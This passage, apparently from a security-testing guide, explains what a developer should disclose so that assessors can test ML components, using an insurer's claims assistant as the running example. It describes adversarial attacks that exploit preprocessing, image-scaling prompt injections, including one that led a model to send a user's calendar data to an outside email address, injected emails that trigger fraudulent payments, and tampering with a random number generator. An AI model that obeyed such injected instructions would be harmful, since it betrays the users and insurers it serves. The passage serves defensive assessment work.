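The tool requires the shape but has defaults for the other three. By default, `preprocessing` subtracts 0 and divides by 1, which changes nothing. An assessor who keeps this default and supplies normalised photographs with a budget of 0.0314 will make the 1.8/255 mistake. If the model already normalises its own input, declaring normalisation in `preprocessing` applies it twice. The default channel position is "first" for this type of model but "last" for models built with the Keras library.

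The budget has to use the same scale as `clip_values`. An example in the HEART library's *Source code for heart_library.estimators.classification.pytorch*, which has a similar interface, allows pixels from 0 to 255 and divides them by 255 before they reach the model. A budget of 8 on that scale would be 8/255 in the *huggingface notebook*, an example for the toolbox, where pixels run from 0 to 1. The notebook also declares a step that enlarges each image from 32 × 32 to 224 × 224, so the attack alters the original image, as a real user would have to, instead of the enlarged copy.

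For tabular data, `clip_values` can hold separate limits for each column. These limits would rule out a car with a negative age, but the developer has to supply them.

### Attacks that ignore preprocessing

Cropping, resizing and compression are harder to account for than normalisation, because they discard information. *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems* (Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini, 2022) measures how this loss affects an attacker who can submit images but sees only the resulting label.

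Their main target was ResNet-18, a publicly available image classifier. They ran several existing attacks against it with different preprocessing in front, and tuned the settings of each attack. They then ran versions that accounted for the preprocessing. The measure was the average L2 distance between the original image and the adversarial example, so a smaller number means a stronger attack. These are the results for one of the attacks, HopSkipJump, when any wrong label counted as success:

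| Preprocessing | Attack ignores it | Attack accounts for it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | – |
| Crop from 256 to 224 pixels a side | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Resize from 1,024 to 224, nearest-neighbour | 16.5 | 3.7 |
| Resize from 1,024 to 224, bilinear | 25.5 | 6.0 |
| Resize from 1,024 to 224, bicubic | 20.6 | 4.5 |
| Reduce each pixel value to 4 bits | 9.7 | 3.1 |
| JPEG compression, quality 60 | 9.2 | 1.5 |
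| Compression by a neural network | 25.1 | 15.8 |

With bilinear resizing, an attack that ignored the preprocessing needed about seven times the distance that it did against the model alone. The paper's introduction gives slightly different figures (3.7 and 28.5) for what appears to be the same comparison.

The reason lies in how such attacks learn from labels. HopSkipJump estimates which direction to move in by trying many small random changes:

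direction ≈ (1/B) Σ φ(x + αu) u

Here B is the number of queries, u is a random direction, α is the step size, and φ is +1 if the altered image fools the classifier and −1 otherwise. If resizing turns several altered images into the same small image, they all receive the same label, so the extra queries add no information.

Nearest-neighbour resizing from 1,024 to 224 pixels a side keeps about one pixel in 21, so an attack that spreads its changes evenly over the original image wastes most of them on pixels that never reach the model. L2 distance grows with the square root of the number of equally changed pixels, so changing every pixel instead of only the kept ones should increase the distance by a factor of about 1,024/224, or 4.6. The measured ratio, 16.5 to 3.7, is about 4.5.

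The improved attacks avoid this waste in two ways. For cropping and resizing, they search for an adversarial example at the size the model uses, then calculate the smallest change to the full-size image that produces it. For steps such as JPEG compression, they favour changes that survive the processing. Knowing the processing step helped less against neural compression. In one targeted attack, where the classifier had to return a particular wrong label, it reduced the distance only from 78.6 to 75.8.

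In the two cases that Sitawarin and colleagues plotted, attacks that ignored preprocessing never caught up with those that accounted for it, even with more queries. Progress levelled off after around 10,000 queries.

An outsider can also work out common preprocessing cheaply. The method starts with two almost identical images that receive different labels. It alters both in ways that a guessed preprocessing step would cancel out, and checks whether the labels stay the same. If a label changes, the guess was wrong. The researchers tested the method on image classifiers hosted on the Hugging Face platform, sampling ten for each experiment:

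| What the attacker had to identify | Average number of queries |
|---|---|
| Any resizing to between 200 and 800 pixels | 632 |
| A resizing set-up from a list of typical ones | 49 |
| Any centre crop | 52 |
| JPEG compression of quality 50 to 100 | 70 |

The number of queries needed to identify arbitrary resizing varied widely, with a standard deviation of 543. The method also works only if the actual preprocessing step is among the guesses, so unusual preprocessing would take more effort to identify. But developers gain little security by hiding standard steps from the assessor, because an attacker can find them with a few hundred queries. An assessor who doesn't look for them may report that the classifier is several times more robust than it is.

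Testing a model without its preprocessing can make attacks look more effective than they are. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (2023) examined attacks built on one model and used against another. Earlier studies had often fed the adversarial examples directly into the target model, or only resized them. The attacks were less effective when each model's default preprocessing was restored. *How stealthy is stealthy?* (2025) reports that even routine image compression can greatly weaken adversarial examples.

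The preprocessing step that matters most depends on the system. In face recognition, preprocessing usually includes another model that finds the face in the picture. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition*, Croft and Du (2025) found that the choice of this face detector could reduce attack success by up to 78%, while the resizing method made relatively little difference. The face detector weakened attacks even when the attacker had full access to the recognition model.

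### Images that change when software shrinks them

An attacker can also exploit the resizing step with an image-scaling attack, making small changes to a large image so that it looks normal at full size but becomes a different picture when software shrinks it. According to *Decamouflage* (2020), Xiao and colleagues demonstrated the attack on the scaling functions of widely used deep-learning frameworks. The insurer's claims handler might open a photograph of a scratched door while the classifier receives one of a crushed door.

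The attack works when the resizing method uses only some of the image's pixels, because the attacker then needs to change only those. Anti-aliasing, which smooths an image before or while shrinking it, makes this harder. *Downscaling Attack and Defense* (2020) found TensorFlow and OpenCV vulnerable with their default settings, and Pillow harder to attack. PyTorch generally used Pillow, but developers could switch to a faster version based on OpenCV. These defaults may have changed since 2020, so the documentation should give the resizing method, the library's version and its anti-aliasing setting.

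Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) applied the idea to language models that accept images. The security firm hid written instructions in pictures so that the text became readable only after the pictures were shrunk. This worked on several products, including the Gemini command-line tool, Gemini's web interface, Vertex AI Studio, Google Assistant on an Android phone and Genspark. In the command-line tool, a picture caused the model to send the user's calendar data to an outside email address. That attack also depended on Zapier, a connected service whose default configuration approved tool calls without asking the user.

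Trail of Bits first had to identify each product's resizing method and library, since the same method can work differently in different libraries. It submitted test patterns such as checkerboards and concentric circles and examined the distortions. Documenting both the method and the library could spare an assessor that work. An assessor without this information might prepare an image for the wrong method, see the attack fail and wrongly conclude that the product is safe.

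The final image size also matters. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, generated images for 300 test cases and gave them to four commercial models. They counted an attack as successful if the model did not report the hidden text at 512 × 512 pixels but did report it after the image was shrunk.

| Size after shrinking | Average success rate |
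|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 58.75% |
| 128 × 128 | 17.68% |
| 224 × 224 | 6.85% |
| 336 × 336 | 5.60% |

A test at 64 pixels could therefore greatly overstate the risk to a product that shrinks images to 336. But an attacker might exceed the lower figures at larger sizes, because the researchers had optimised their image generator for 64 pixels. A model can also read the hidden text without obeying it. When the researchers placed the images in web pages that an AI agent was using, they changed the agent's behaviour in only about 4% of cases.

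Attacks that adapt to their target succeed more often. In *Chameleon*, Zeeshan and Satti (2025) used the responses of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to refine each image. They report a success rate of 84.5%, compared with 32.1% for attacks that did not adapt. They tested only one model, and the rate is not directly comparable with those in the table.

Defences also need testing against adaptive attacks. In *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks*, Gao et al. (2022) designed an attack that targets the resizing step and the classifier together. They found that most existing defences against image-scaling attacks were ineffective against it, and demonstrated the problem on a commercial image-analysis service. Zhao and colleagues propose a detector that checks whether the model's reading of an image stays consistent at different sizes. It reduced attack success from 61.4% to 24.3%, and from 42.5% to 15.0%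 against attackers who had one round to adapt to it.

Trail of Bits recommends limiting the size of uploads instead of shrinking them. If a product has to shrink images, it should show users the version the model receives. The insurer could show its claims handlers the 224-pixel image next to the original.

### How the output format limits the choice of tests

The assessor needs to know what the component returns, because this determines how much each query reveals. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) distinguishes attacks that need the model's gradients, attacks that need scores such as class probabilities, and attacks that need only the final label.

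| Output | Suitable technique | What it means for the number of queries |
|---|---|---|
| Label only | Start with an image that already gets the wrong label, then make it more like the original | Often thousands for each image |
| Scores for the top few labels | Keep changes that raise the score of the wrong label | Each query can show progress, but only while that label is on the list |
| Scores for all labels | Estimate the gradient, or search using any label's score | Each query can show progress towards any label |
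| Structured text, such as a tool call | Compare each field with the expected value | Repeat each attack if the output varies |
| Free text | Search for an exact string, or have a person or another model judge it | Repeat as above, and allow for mistakes by the judge |

Suppose the insurer's classifier grades a photograph as "minor", and a small alteration raises the score for "severe" from 0.11 to 0.14. The label stays the same, but the assessor can see from the score that the alteration helped. If the component rounds scores to one decimal place, both appear as 0.1 and the assessor can't see the change. The documentation should therefore state how many labels receive a score and how precisely the component reports it.

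Testing still takes many queries when the component returns scores. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels contains 150,528 values. Estimating a single gradient by querying just above and just below each value would take 301,056 queries. Practical attacks test a sample of values or directions instead.

Access to scores reduces the number of queries an attack needs, but it is hard to say exactly by how much. ETSI rates the query efficiency of ZOO, which estimates gradients from scores, as medium, and that of the label-only Boundary Attack as low. But it also rates Square Attack as low, although that attack uses scores and its paper's title describes it as "query-efficient". The ratings are too coarse for an assessor to use in planning a query budget.

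*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* said in 2017 that most real-world settings provided neither gradients nor scores, whereas *How stealthy is stealthy?* says that computer-vision services often reveal the scores for the top labels. The assessor therefore has to check which outputs the particular product reveals. The insurer's classifier calculates a score for every damage grade, but the claim file contains only one grade. The assessor can use the scores to find weaknesses quickly, then repeat the attack with labels alone to estimate how much effort an outsider would need.

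The assessor also needs to know whether the scores are probabilities or logits, the raw values from which the software calculates probabilities. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox recommends logits where possible because they make attacks more efficient. If two labels have logits of 20 and 0, the first has a probability of about 0.999999998. Software that stores probabilities as 32-bit numbers rounds this to 1, so small changes to the image may appear to have no effect even though the logits change.

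Confusing the two formats also distorts the calculation. If the component returns probabilities of 1 and 0 but the assessor's tool treats them as logits, the tool converts them to probabilities again and gets about 0.73 and 0.27. The attack then uses values that make a confident model look unsure.

A structured payment request from the insurer's assistant is easier to check than a free-text summary. OWASP notes that simple patterns cannot detect some harmful outputs, so a person or a generative model needs to evaluate them. Zhao and colleagues used a separate language model to classify whether each response had recovered the hidden text, so their success rates depend partly on that model's classifications.

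If the insurer's software discards malformed payment requests and prompts the assistant to retry, the assessor also needs to see the discarded requests, because one of them may have named the attacker's account.

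## How do seeds, sampling settings and serving configuration affect a result?

The same injected email can fail on one run and succeed on the next, so an assessor can learn little from a single run about how often an attack works. To decide how many runs are needed and interpret the results, the assessor needs to know where randomness enters the component, which settings control it, and what software and hardware the model runs on.

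### Where randomness enters

A language model gives each possible next token a logit, z, which the software turns into a probability using the temperature, T:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Suppose the assistant has two plausible next tokens. One begins a referral to a claims handler and has a logit of 4, and the other begins a payment request and has a logit of 1. The payment token has a probability of 4.7% at a temperature of 1, 0.25% at 0.5 and 18% at 2. At a temperature of zero the formula would divide by zero, so the software picks the token with the highest logit, which is called greedy decoding.

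Another common setting, top-p, keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to a chosen total and discards the rest. At a temperature of 1, the referral token has a 95.3% probability, so a top-p of 0.95 would remove the payment token, but a top-p of 0.99 would keep it. If the assessor tests with 0.95 and the insurer deploys with 0.99, the assessor will never see the payment, however many times they repeat the test.

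To choose among the remaining tokens, the software draws a number from a pseudo-random generator. Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023), in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, describe the method behind most popular generators, which calculates each number from the previous one:

Xₙ₊₁ = (aXₙ + c) mod m

The seed is the starting value, X₀, of a random number generator. A simple generator might compute each number from the previous one as Xₙ₊₁ = (5Xₙ + 3) mod 16. A seed of 7 then always produces 6, 1, 8, 11, and a seed of 2 always produces 13, 4, 7, 6. Real generators use far larger numbers. Libraries use different generators, so the seed alone does not identify the sequence. NumPy's default is PCG64, while PyTorch uses Philox on CUDA GPUs. The documentation should therefore name the generator and the library version along with the seed.

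Randomness can enter in other places too. Some defences randomly alter each input before the model receives it. Some components, such as image generators that gradually refine noise into an image, start from a random state. Many attacks on image classifiers also begin at a random point near the original image, so the assessor should record the testing tool's seed as well as the component's. The model's arithmetic can also give slightly different results depending on the server's hardware and how many requests it handles at once.

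### Why temperature zero can still give different answers

Greedy decoding (temperature zero) can produce different text from the same prompt, even though it involves no random draw. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) reports a test on Qwen3-235B, a large model whose weights anyone can download. The company sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and received 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 answers continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and eight with "New York City".

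The cause lies in how computers round numbers. A floating-point number keeps only a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can change its result:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

A server processes requests from several users together in a batch. The batch size affects how the software divides up long sums, and therefore the order in which it adds the numbers, which can slightly change the logits. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, which no individual user can see or control. A tiny difference in the logits matters only when two tokens are almost tied, but once the software picks a different token, the rest of the answer can change too.

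Yuan, Li and colleagues measured the effect of hardware as well in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (2025). They ran four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with greedy decoding on 12 set-ups, combining two types of graphics processor (GPU), two GPU counts and three batch sizes. They also compared number formats. BF16, a common 16-bit format, keeps 7 binary digits after the leading 1, while the 32-bit format FP32 keeps 23.

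The largest effect on accuracy appeared in a reasoning model, one that writes out long intermediate steps, on a mathematics test of 30 problems. The standard deviation of its score across the 12 set-ups was 9.15 percentage points in BF16, or almost three problems, and zero in FP32. On a larger mathematics test, the standard deviation was 1.04 points in BF16 and 0.12 in FP32, but more than 90% of the answers still diverged at some point in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32.

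Yuan and colleagues give an example of this. On one set-up, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. On another, it gave "know" 46.64% and "have" 46.65%. The insurer's assistant could similarly switch between a referral and a payment request if the two were nearly tied.

The two studies disagree about part of the explanation. Yuan and colleagues say that GPU thread scheduling determines the order of the sums. Thinking Machines Lab disputes this because it repeated the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got exactly the same result each time. It argues that the operations a language model uses to produce text are repeatable if the batch stays the same. Yuan and colleagues varied the batch size and the hardware, so their results fit this explanation too. If Thinking Machines Lab is right, an assessor who controls the server can make runs repeatable by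 keeping the batch constant.

Thinking Machines Lab also rewrote the relevant operations so that batch size no longer affected the order of the sums. All 1,000 answers were then identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the time for 1,000 requests rose from 26 to 42 seconds. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a widely used program for running language models, had the same problem and adopted this solution. Gond, Kamath and colleagues, in *LLM-42*, point out that such operations slow down every request, even those that don't need a repeatable answer, and propose an alternative.

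Fixing the batch problem makes answers repeatable on one set-up, but a different GPU or software version may still change them. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) addresses differences between GPU types. An assessor can use a repeatable mode to replay and study a failure. If the insurer does not use that mode in production, the assessor should measure the failure rate without it.

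### What providers promise about seeds

None of the provider documentation described here guarantees identical outputs. OpenAI introduced a seed setting in November 2023. Its guide *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023), now archived, promised "(mostly) consistent outputs" from two models. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* still describes the setting for the Chat Completions interface, again with the word "mostly". A user's post on the company's forum, *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, reports that OpenAI has marked the setting as deprecated in Chat Completions and that the newer Responses interface lacks it. An assessor should confirm this in the current reference pages before relying on a seed.

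Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, calls its seed setting a preview feature and promises only its "best effort". It says requests that allow longer answers will generally be less repeatable. Microsoft and OpenAI both return a "system fingerprint", a code for the configuration behind the model. If the code changes between two runs, the provider has changed something that may affect the output. An assessor should save the code with every response, though the batch size can change even when the code stays the same.

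Anthropic warned in the documentation for an older interface that even a temperature of 0.0 would not make results fully deterministic. Default settings can also change. In 2025 Anthropic lowered its default top-p from 0.999 to 0.99 for all models, according to its *Release Notes*. Suppose the model gives a 0.5% probability to a token that leads the assistant to request a fraudulent payment, and 99.5% to a safe token. The payment token could be sampled under the old default but not under the new one. An assessor who left top-p unset would see the failure disappear and might attribute this to the insurer's latest fix.

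Software between the assessor and the model can also alter the settings. Agno's *Honor temperature=0 on Claude for deterministic output* (2026) describes a bug in the company's library for building assistants. The library treated a temperature of 0 as unset, so Claude ran at the default of nearly 1.0. The assessor should therefore check the settings in the request that reaches the provider, which may differ from those in the test script.

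### How many trials a test needs

If an attack succeeds with probability p in each of n independent trials, the chance of seeing at least one success is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an attack succeeds with probability p on each independent trial, assessors need at least ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) trials for a 95% chance of seeing it succeed at least once. An attack that works 1% of the time needs 299 trials.

| How often the attack succeeds | Trials for a 95% chance of seeing it |
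|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The same formula gives an upper limit on the success rate when an assessor sees no successes. After n trials, the 95% upper limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n, so the true rate could still be about 3% after 100 trials. If a criminal can send the insurer 1,000 emails, even a 1% rate makes at least one success almost certain.

Small numbers of successes are also hard to compare. Suppose an attack works in 3 of 100 trials before a fix and in none of 100 afterwards. If the fix did nothing and the three successes were spread at random among the 200 trials, all three would fall in the first 100 about 12% of the time. The assessor would need more trials to conclude that the fix worked.

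Repeating one injected email can miss attacks that testing many emails would find. If every email works 1% of the time, 299 runs of one email are as informative as one run of each of 299 emails. But if 1% of emails work every time and the rest never do, repeating a single email will probably never produce a successful attack. The assessor doesn't know in advance which case applies, so a test plan should include many emails and several runs of each.

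### Why repeats under one seed may count only once

The formula assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose the assistant runs on a fully deterministic server, and a certain email would succeed under 30% of all seeds. The assessor sends it 100 times, resetting the seed to 42 before each run. Every run uses the same random draws, so either all 100 attempts succeed or none do. The test has a 70% chance of missing the problem, the same as a single run.

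The assessor has only one observation. If the attack fails, the upper limit from the formula is 1 − 0.05^(1/1), or 95%, instead of the 3% a reader would infer from "0 out of 100". Using 100 different seeds would solve this. The assessor should record each seed, because one that produces a failure can help the developer reproduce it.

On an ordinary server, small differences in the arithmetic can make repeats under one seed diverge, but the repeats are still not fully independent. In a test by Thinking Machines Lab, all 1,000 answers began with the same 102 tokens. If an assistant decided on a payment within its first 102 tokens, the 1,000 repeats in such a test would amount to only one observation of that decision. A cache that returns a stored answer can also link trials, as can the assistant's memory of the previous attempt. The documentation should explain how to switch off or reset the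 cache and the memory.

The insurer may also fix the seed in production so that it can reproduce outputs that people complain about. On a deterministic server, an email that works once would then work every time, and an attacker could perfect it on a small claim before using it on a large one.

### How refusals vary with seed and temperature

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how often chance changes whether a model refuses a harmful request. He ran 876 such requests 20 times on each of four open-weight models, using five seeds at each of four temperatures. Another language model labelled every response as a refusal, partial help or compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests received more than one label across the 20 runs.

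The share also rose with temperature for most models. These are the percentages of requests that received different labels when only the seed changed:

| Temperature | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.1 | 9.2 | 12.0 | 4.9 |
| 0.3 | 12.7 | 15.4 | 17.6 | 9.9 |
| 0.7 | 17.2 | 20.1 | 18.6 | 11.3 |
| 1.0 | 23.6 | 22.8 | 18.4 | 12.6 |

A lower temperature made the decisions more consistent, but not necessarily safer. Full compliance was least common (3.0%) at a temperature of 1.0. Larsen suggests that the models may have written less coherent answers at that setting instead of refusing more reliably.

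Some of the changes came from the judge. At temperature zero, Qwen 2.5 gave identical responses under all five seeds for 154 requests, but the judge's labels differed for nine of them. The judge ran at its default temperature of 1.0, which probably contributed. An assessor who uses a model as a judge should also record the judge's sampling settings and measure its consistency by having it label some responses several times.

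The choice of labels also affects how stable a model appears. Counting partial help as refusal reduced the average share of requests with changing labels from 24.9% to 11.4%. In Larsen's detailed analysis of Llama, responses to copyright requests were especially unstable, and 89% of the 112 requests fell below his stability threshold. Results from these requests are weak evidence of whether a model would obey an instruction hidden in an email.

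Larsen recommends one run per request at temperature zero, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones, based on how often a small sample gives the same majority label as the full set of runs. For Llama, a single run agreed with the majority 98.7% of the time at temperature zero and 90.3% at 1.0. But security assessors usually care about rare failures, which a majority label hides. If a model refuses 19 times and complies once, its majority label is "refusal", although an attacker who keeps trying will succeed. Three runs have only a 14% chance of catching a failure that occurs 5% of the time.

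Larsen also calculated the expected number of attempts before the first success. The median was two among the combinations of model and request that produced compliance at least once. Only 454 of the 3,504 combinations (13%) did so, and the median leaves out any that succeed too rarely to have done so in 20 runs.

The study used small models with no system prompt and direct requests, with no attempt to trick the model, so its percentages would not transfer to the insurer's assistant. The assessor can still use the same design by running each injected email under several seeds at the temperature the insurer uses.

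### How to test a randomised defence

Suppose that, to disrupt adversarial examples, the insurer's photo classifier crops each upload at a random position before grading it. An altered photograph might receive the wrong grade in 30% of crops. If the assessor submits it once, the attack will probably fail, but a claimant who can upload it five times has an 83% chance of at least one success.

An attack that searches for a better photograph step by step has a further problem. It compares the results of small changes, and the random crop may affect those results more than the changes do. The assessor can reduce this noise by testing each candidate under many crops and averaging the scores. With access to the model's internals, the assessor can average the gradients instead:

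average gradient = (1/m) Σ ∇L(f(tᵢ(x)))

Here x is the photograph, tᵢ is one random crop, f is the classifier, L measures how close the attack is to its goal, and m is the number of crops. The random error shrinks with the square root of m, so 100 crops reduce it to a tenth. They also require 100 times as many queries, so an attack that normally takes 10,000 queries would take a million.

After the search, the assessor should measure the success rate on new crops, because the finished photograph may work better on the crops that guided the search than on others.

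If the developer doesn't disclose the random crop, the assessor's tool will treat each answer as final. It may reject a photograph that works 30% of the time because the first attempt failed, which will make the classifier look more robust than it is. Or it may stop after one lucky success and report an unreliable attack as reliable. Sending the same photograph 20 times might reveal the randomness, but if the component returns only a grade, small changes in its scores may not show.

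A fixed seed in the test copy causes a different error. Every photograph receives the same crop, so the assessor may find an attack that always works in the test but rarely works in production. The documentation should state what the defence randomises, over what range, and whether it randomises again for each request. The assessor also needs to know whether one person can submit the same input repeatedly.

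Some randomised defences do their own averaging. Randomised smoothing adds random noise to many copies of an input, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. It can also estimate a radius around the input within which no alteration should change that label. Dahiya and colleagues give the formula, which simplifies as follows when the software treats all the other labels as one:

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

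σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p is a cautious lower estimate of how often the winning label appears, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.98, the radius is about 0.51. If p falls to 0.90, it shrinks to 0.32. The number of noisy copies matters because a small sample gives a lower cautious estimate. Certifying a radius of 4σ with 99.9% confidence takes roughly 100,000 copies. An assessor who reduces the number to save time is therefore testing a different defence from the one the developer described.

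### Attacks through the random-number generator

The calculation also relies on the noise having the stated distribution. Dahiya and colleagues asked what an attacker could do by tampering only with the random number generator that supplies the noise. They altered the source code of PCG64 so that NumPy's noise no longer followed a normal distribution, then certified 500 small images using 10,000 noisy copies of each.

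The most effective change made all the noise positive by controlling a single bit in each 64-bit number. In an extreme case, the certified radius for one image became 81 times too large, and 28% of the images in the comparison had a radius more than 1.5 times the correct one. Dahiya and colleagues cite earlier research that found adversarial examples for 17% of inputs at 1.5 times the correct radius and 53% at twice that radius. An insurer relying on the false certificate would dismiss alterations that could change the grade.

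The classifier's accuracy did not fall enough to raise suspicion. At their default settings, NIST's standard randomness tests, designed for cryptography, also missed the tampering. They examine the stream of bits, whereas smoothing depends on the distribution of the noise that the software generates from those bits.

This attack is much harder than uploading a photograph because the attacker needs control over the generator, for example through a cloud service or an altered library. But Dahiya and colleagues point to a precedent in cryptography, where the United States National Security Agency promoted a generator with a backdoor. If a component relies on random noise, the assessor should check that the installed library matches the official release and examine the noise itself. In the extreme case above, a plot would show no negative values. Milder changes would be harder to see, but one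 that affected only some of the numbers still inflated a radius by a factor of 18.

### Why the same model can behave differently

A model's name does not fully identify what the assessor is testing. The developer may retrain the insurer's classifier under the same name, and because training uses random draws, retraining on the same data can produce a different model. A rented language model can change between versions, and several companies may host the same open-weight model with different software. Some hosts also quantise the weights, which means storing them with fewer bits to save memory and money.

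Willison (2025), in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, reported an early comparison by the firm Artificial Analysis of companies hosting gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The firm found surprising differences between hosts on a mathematics test, even though it ran the test 32 times for each. Artificial Analysis (2026) repeated the comparison in August with three models, comparing each host with a copy it ran itself from the official weights.

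For gpt-oss-120b, some hosts scored 22% on a tool-calling test, compared with 37% for the reference copy. Some also produced far fewer reasoning tokens at the same requested setting. For GLM-5.2, the hosts with the strictest limits on answer length scored no more than half the reference score on difficult questions, because the limit cut off the model's reasoning. But most hosts of DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the reference.

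A test copy of a model can easily go wrong, as happened with Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes running it on vLLM, another program for serving language models. On a benchmark of 4,000 requests, Moonshot's own service produced 1,286 successful tool calls, but the vLLM copy produced only 218. The main cause was a missing marker at the end of the prompt, without which the model often continued in plain text instead of calling a tool. vLLM's parser also discarded some calls because their labels had an unexpected form. After repairs, the copy produced 971 or 1,007 successful calls (the account gives both figures).

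If the insurer's assistant had used such a copy, a security test might have found very few fraudulent payments because most payment requests failed. The test could also have found dangers that the official service prevents. Moonshot's service restricts the model to the tools listed in the current request, but vLLM did not, and the model sometimes called a tool listed earlier in the conversation.

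Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributes a significant share of the odd benchmark results for one Kimi model to users choosing the wrong sampling settings. The company's service now enforces a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95 in the model's reasoning mode, so an assessor using that service cannot test the mode at temperature zero. Moonshot also found widespread differences between hosts. It sells access to the model too, so it has an interest in that finding, but Artificial Analysis found similar problems with other companies' models.

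These comparisons mostly measure accuracy, and a host that lowers accuracy could make attacks either easier or harder. Durner reports on his personal blog that security evaluation results for the smaller gpt-oss-20b sometimes differed by 10 percentage points or more between two set-ups. The set-ups used different GPUs and different serving software, so the comparison cannot show which was responsible.

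Chance can also produce differences that look like the effect of a setting. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* describes running gpt-oss with various prompts and temperatures on a test of 198 science questions. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but the differences were not statistically significant. With 198 questions, each score has a standard error of about 3 points. An assessor comparing two hosts should repeat the test on each and check whether the gap exceeds the normal variation between runs.

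Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.0 Methodology* shows a good way to record a serving configuration. For each reference copy, it lists the number and type of GPUs, the versions of the serving software and GPU libraries, the numerical precision, the exact weights, and the settings used to start the server, including the parser for tool calls. It also dates every result, since hosts can change their systems. A customer of a commercial host may not be able to get all of this, but can at least record the host, the model version, the sampling settings, the length limits and any fingerprint.

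The insurer has a second provider that takes over when the first is unavailable. Even if both offer a model with the same name, the second may use a different numerical precision, parse tool calls differently or lack the first provider's content filter. The assessor should test each provider separately and save the provider's name with every response. Otherwise, a brief outage during the test could mix results from two configurations.

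## What must be disclosed about system prompts and prompt structure?

Two tests with the same model, sampling settings and server can give different results if the software around the model supplied different text before the attack. This text is the initialisation prompt, meaning everything in the model's context (the sequence of tokens it reads) before the user's first message.

The system prompt is the best-known part, but an assessor who receives nothing else is still missing several others.

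### The parts of the prompt and their order

Some models distinguish the provider's instructions from developer messages, which come from the firm that builds a product on the model. Examples show the model a few sample inputs with good answers. Tool descriptions give the name, purpose and arguments of each function the model can call. The software may also add stored memory and retrieved text, which can change with every request.

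Suppose the insurer's provider hosts OpenAI's gpt-oss. The software might assemble the claims assistant's context in this order, giving each part a role, which is a label for the kind of text it contains:

| Order | Part | Role | Can an outsider influence it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model's identity, today's date, how much to reason | System | No |
| 2 | Insurer's standing instructions | Developer | No |
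| 3 | Examples of well-handled emails | Developer | Only if staff copied them from real claims |
| 4 | Tool descriptions | Developer | Not here, but yes if another company supplies a tool |
| 5 | Notes from earlier emails | Developer | Yes, through the assistant that wrote them |
| 6 | Policy passages | User | Not the wording, but the email affects which passages the search returns |
| 7 | Email and text from its attachments | User | Yes |
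| Later | Claim record | Tool | Yes, in part |

The initialisation prompt ends at row 6. The last two rows show where the claimant's text and the tool results join it.

gpt-oss uses the roles to settle conflicts between instructions. According to OpenAI, system text has the highest priority, followed by developer text, user text and tool results. In the insurer's layout, a claimant who got an instruction into the assistant's notes would raise its priority from user to developer level. An assessor who received the text without role labels would not see this weakness.

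A guard model is a separate model that screens what goes into or comes out of the main one. Its instructions are separate from the main model's, so they do not appear in the table. The assessor needs them too, along with a description of what the guard receives. A guard that receives the email but not the attachment cannot catch an instruction hidden in an attached repair estimate.

Leaving out the guard can change the result considerably. In *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025), adding a guard model and simple prompt rules to a research assistant reduced the success rate of 2,200 attacks from 24.0% to 3.7%. These figures measure the combined effect, so the contribution of the prompt rules can't be separated out.

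### What a chat template does

The insurer's software stores the parts of the prompt as a list of labelled messages, and the chat template turns the list into one sequence. Here is a shortened prompt before and after this step, with the special markers described in words:

| Before: the insurer's list | After: the sequence the model reads |
|---|---|
| Developer message: "Refer payments above €1,000 to a claims handler." | A marker that opens a message, the word "developer", a marker that ends the label, the instruction, and a marker that closes the message |
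| User message: "Please pay for my new door." | The same markers, with the word "user" and the email between them |
| Nothing | A marker that opens a message and the word "assistant", after which the model writes its reply |

Different model families use different markers. OpenAI trained gpt-oss on a template called harmony and warns that the model "will not work correctly" without it.

Harmony also shows why an assessor should ask for the assembled text instead of relying on the names of its parts. Its "system message" holds the model's identity, the date, the reasoning level and a few technical settings. The instructions most people would call the system prompt go into the developer message, followed by the tool descriptions. If the assessor asks for the system message and the insurer answers literally, the assessor will not receive the payment rules.

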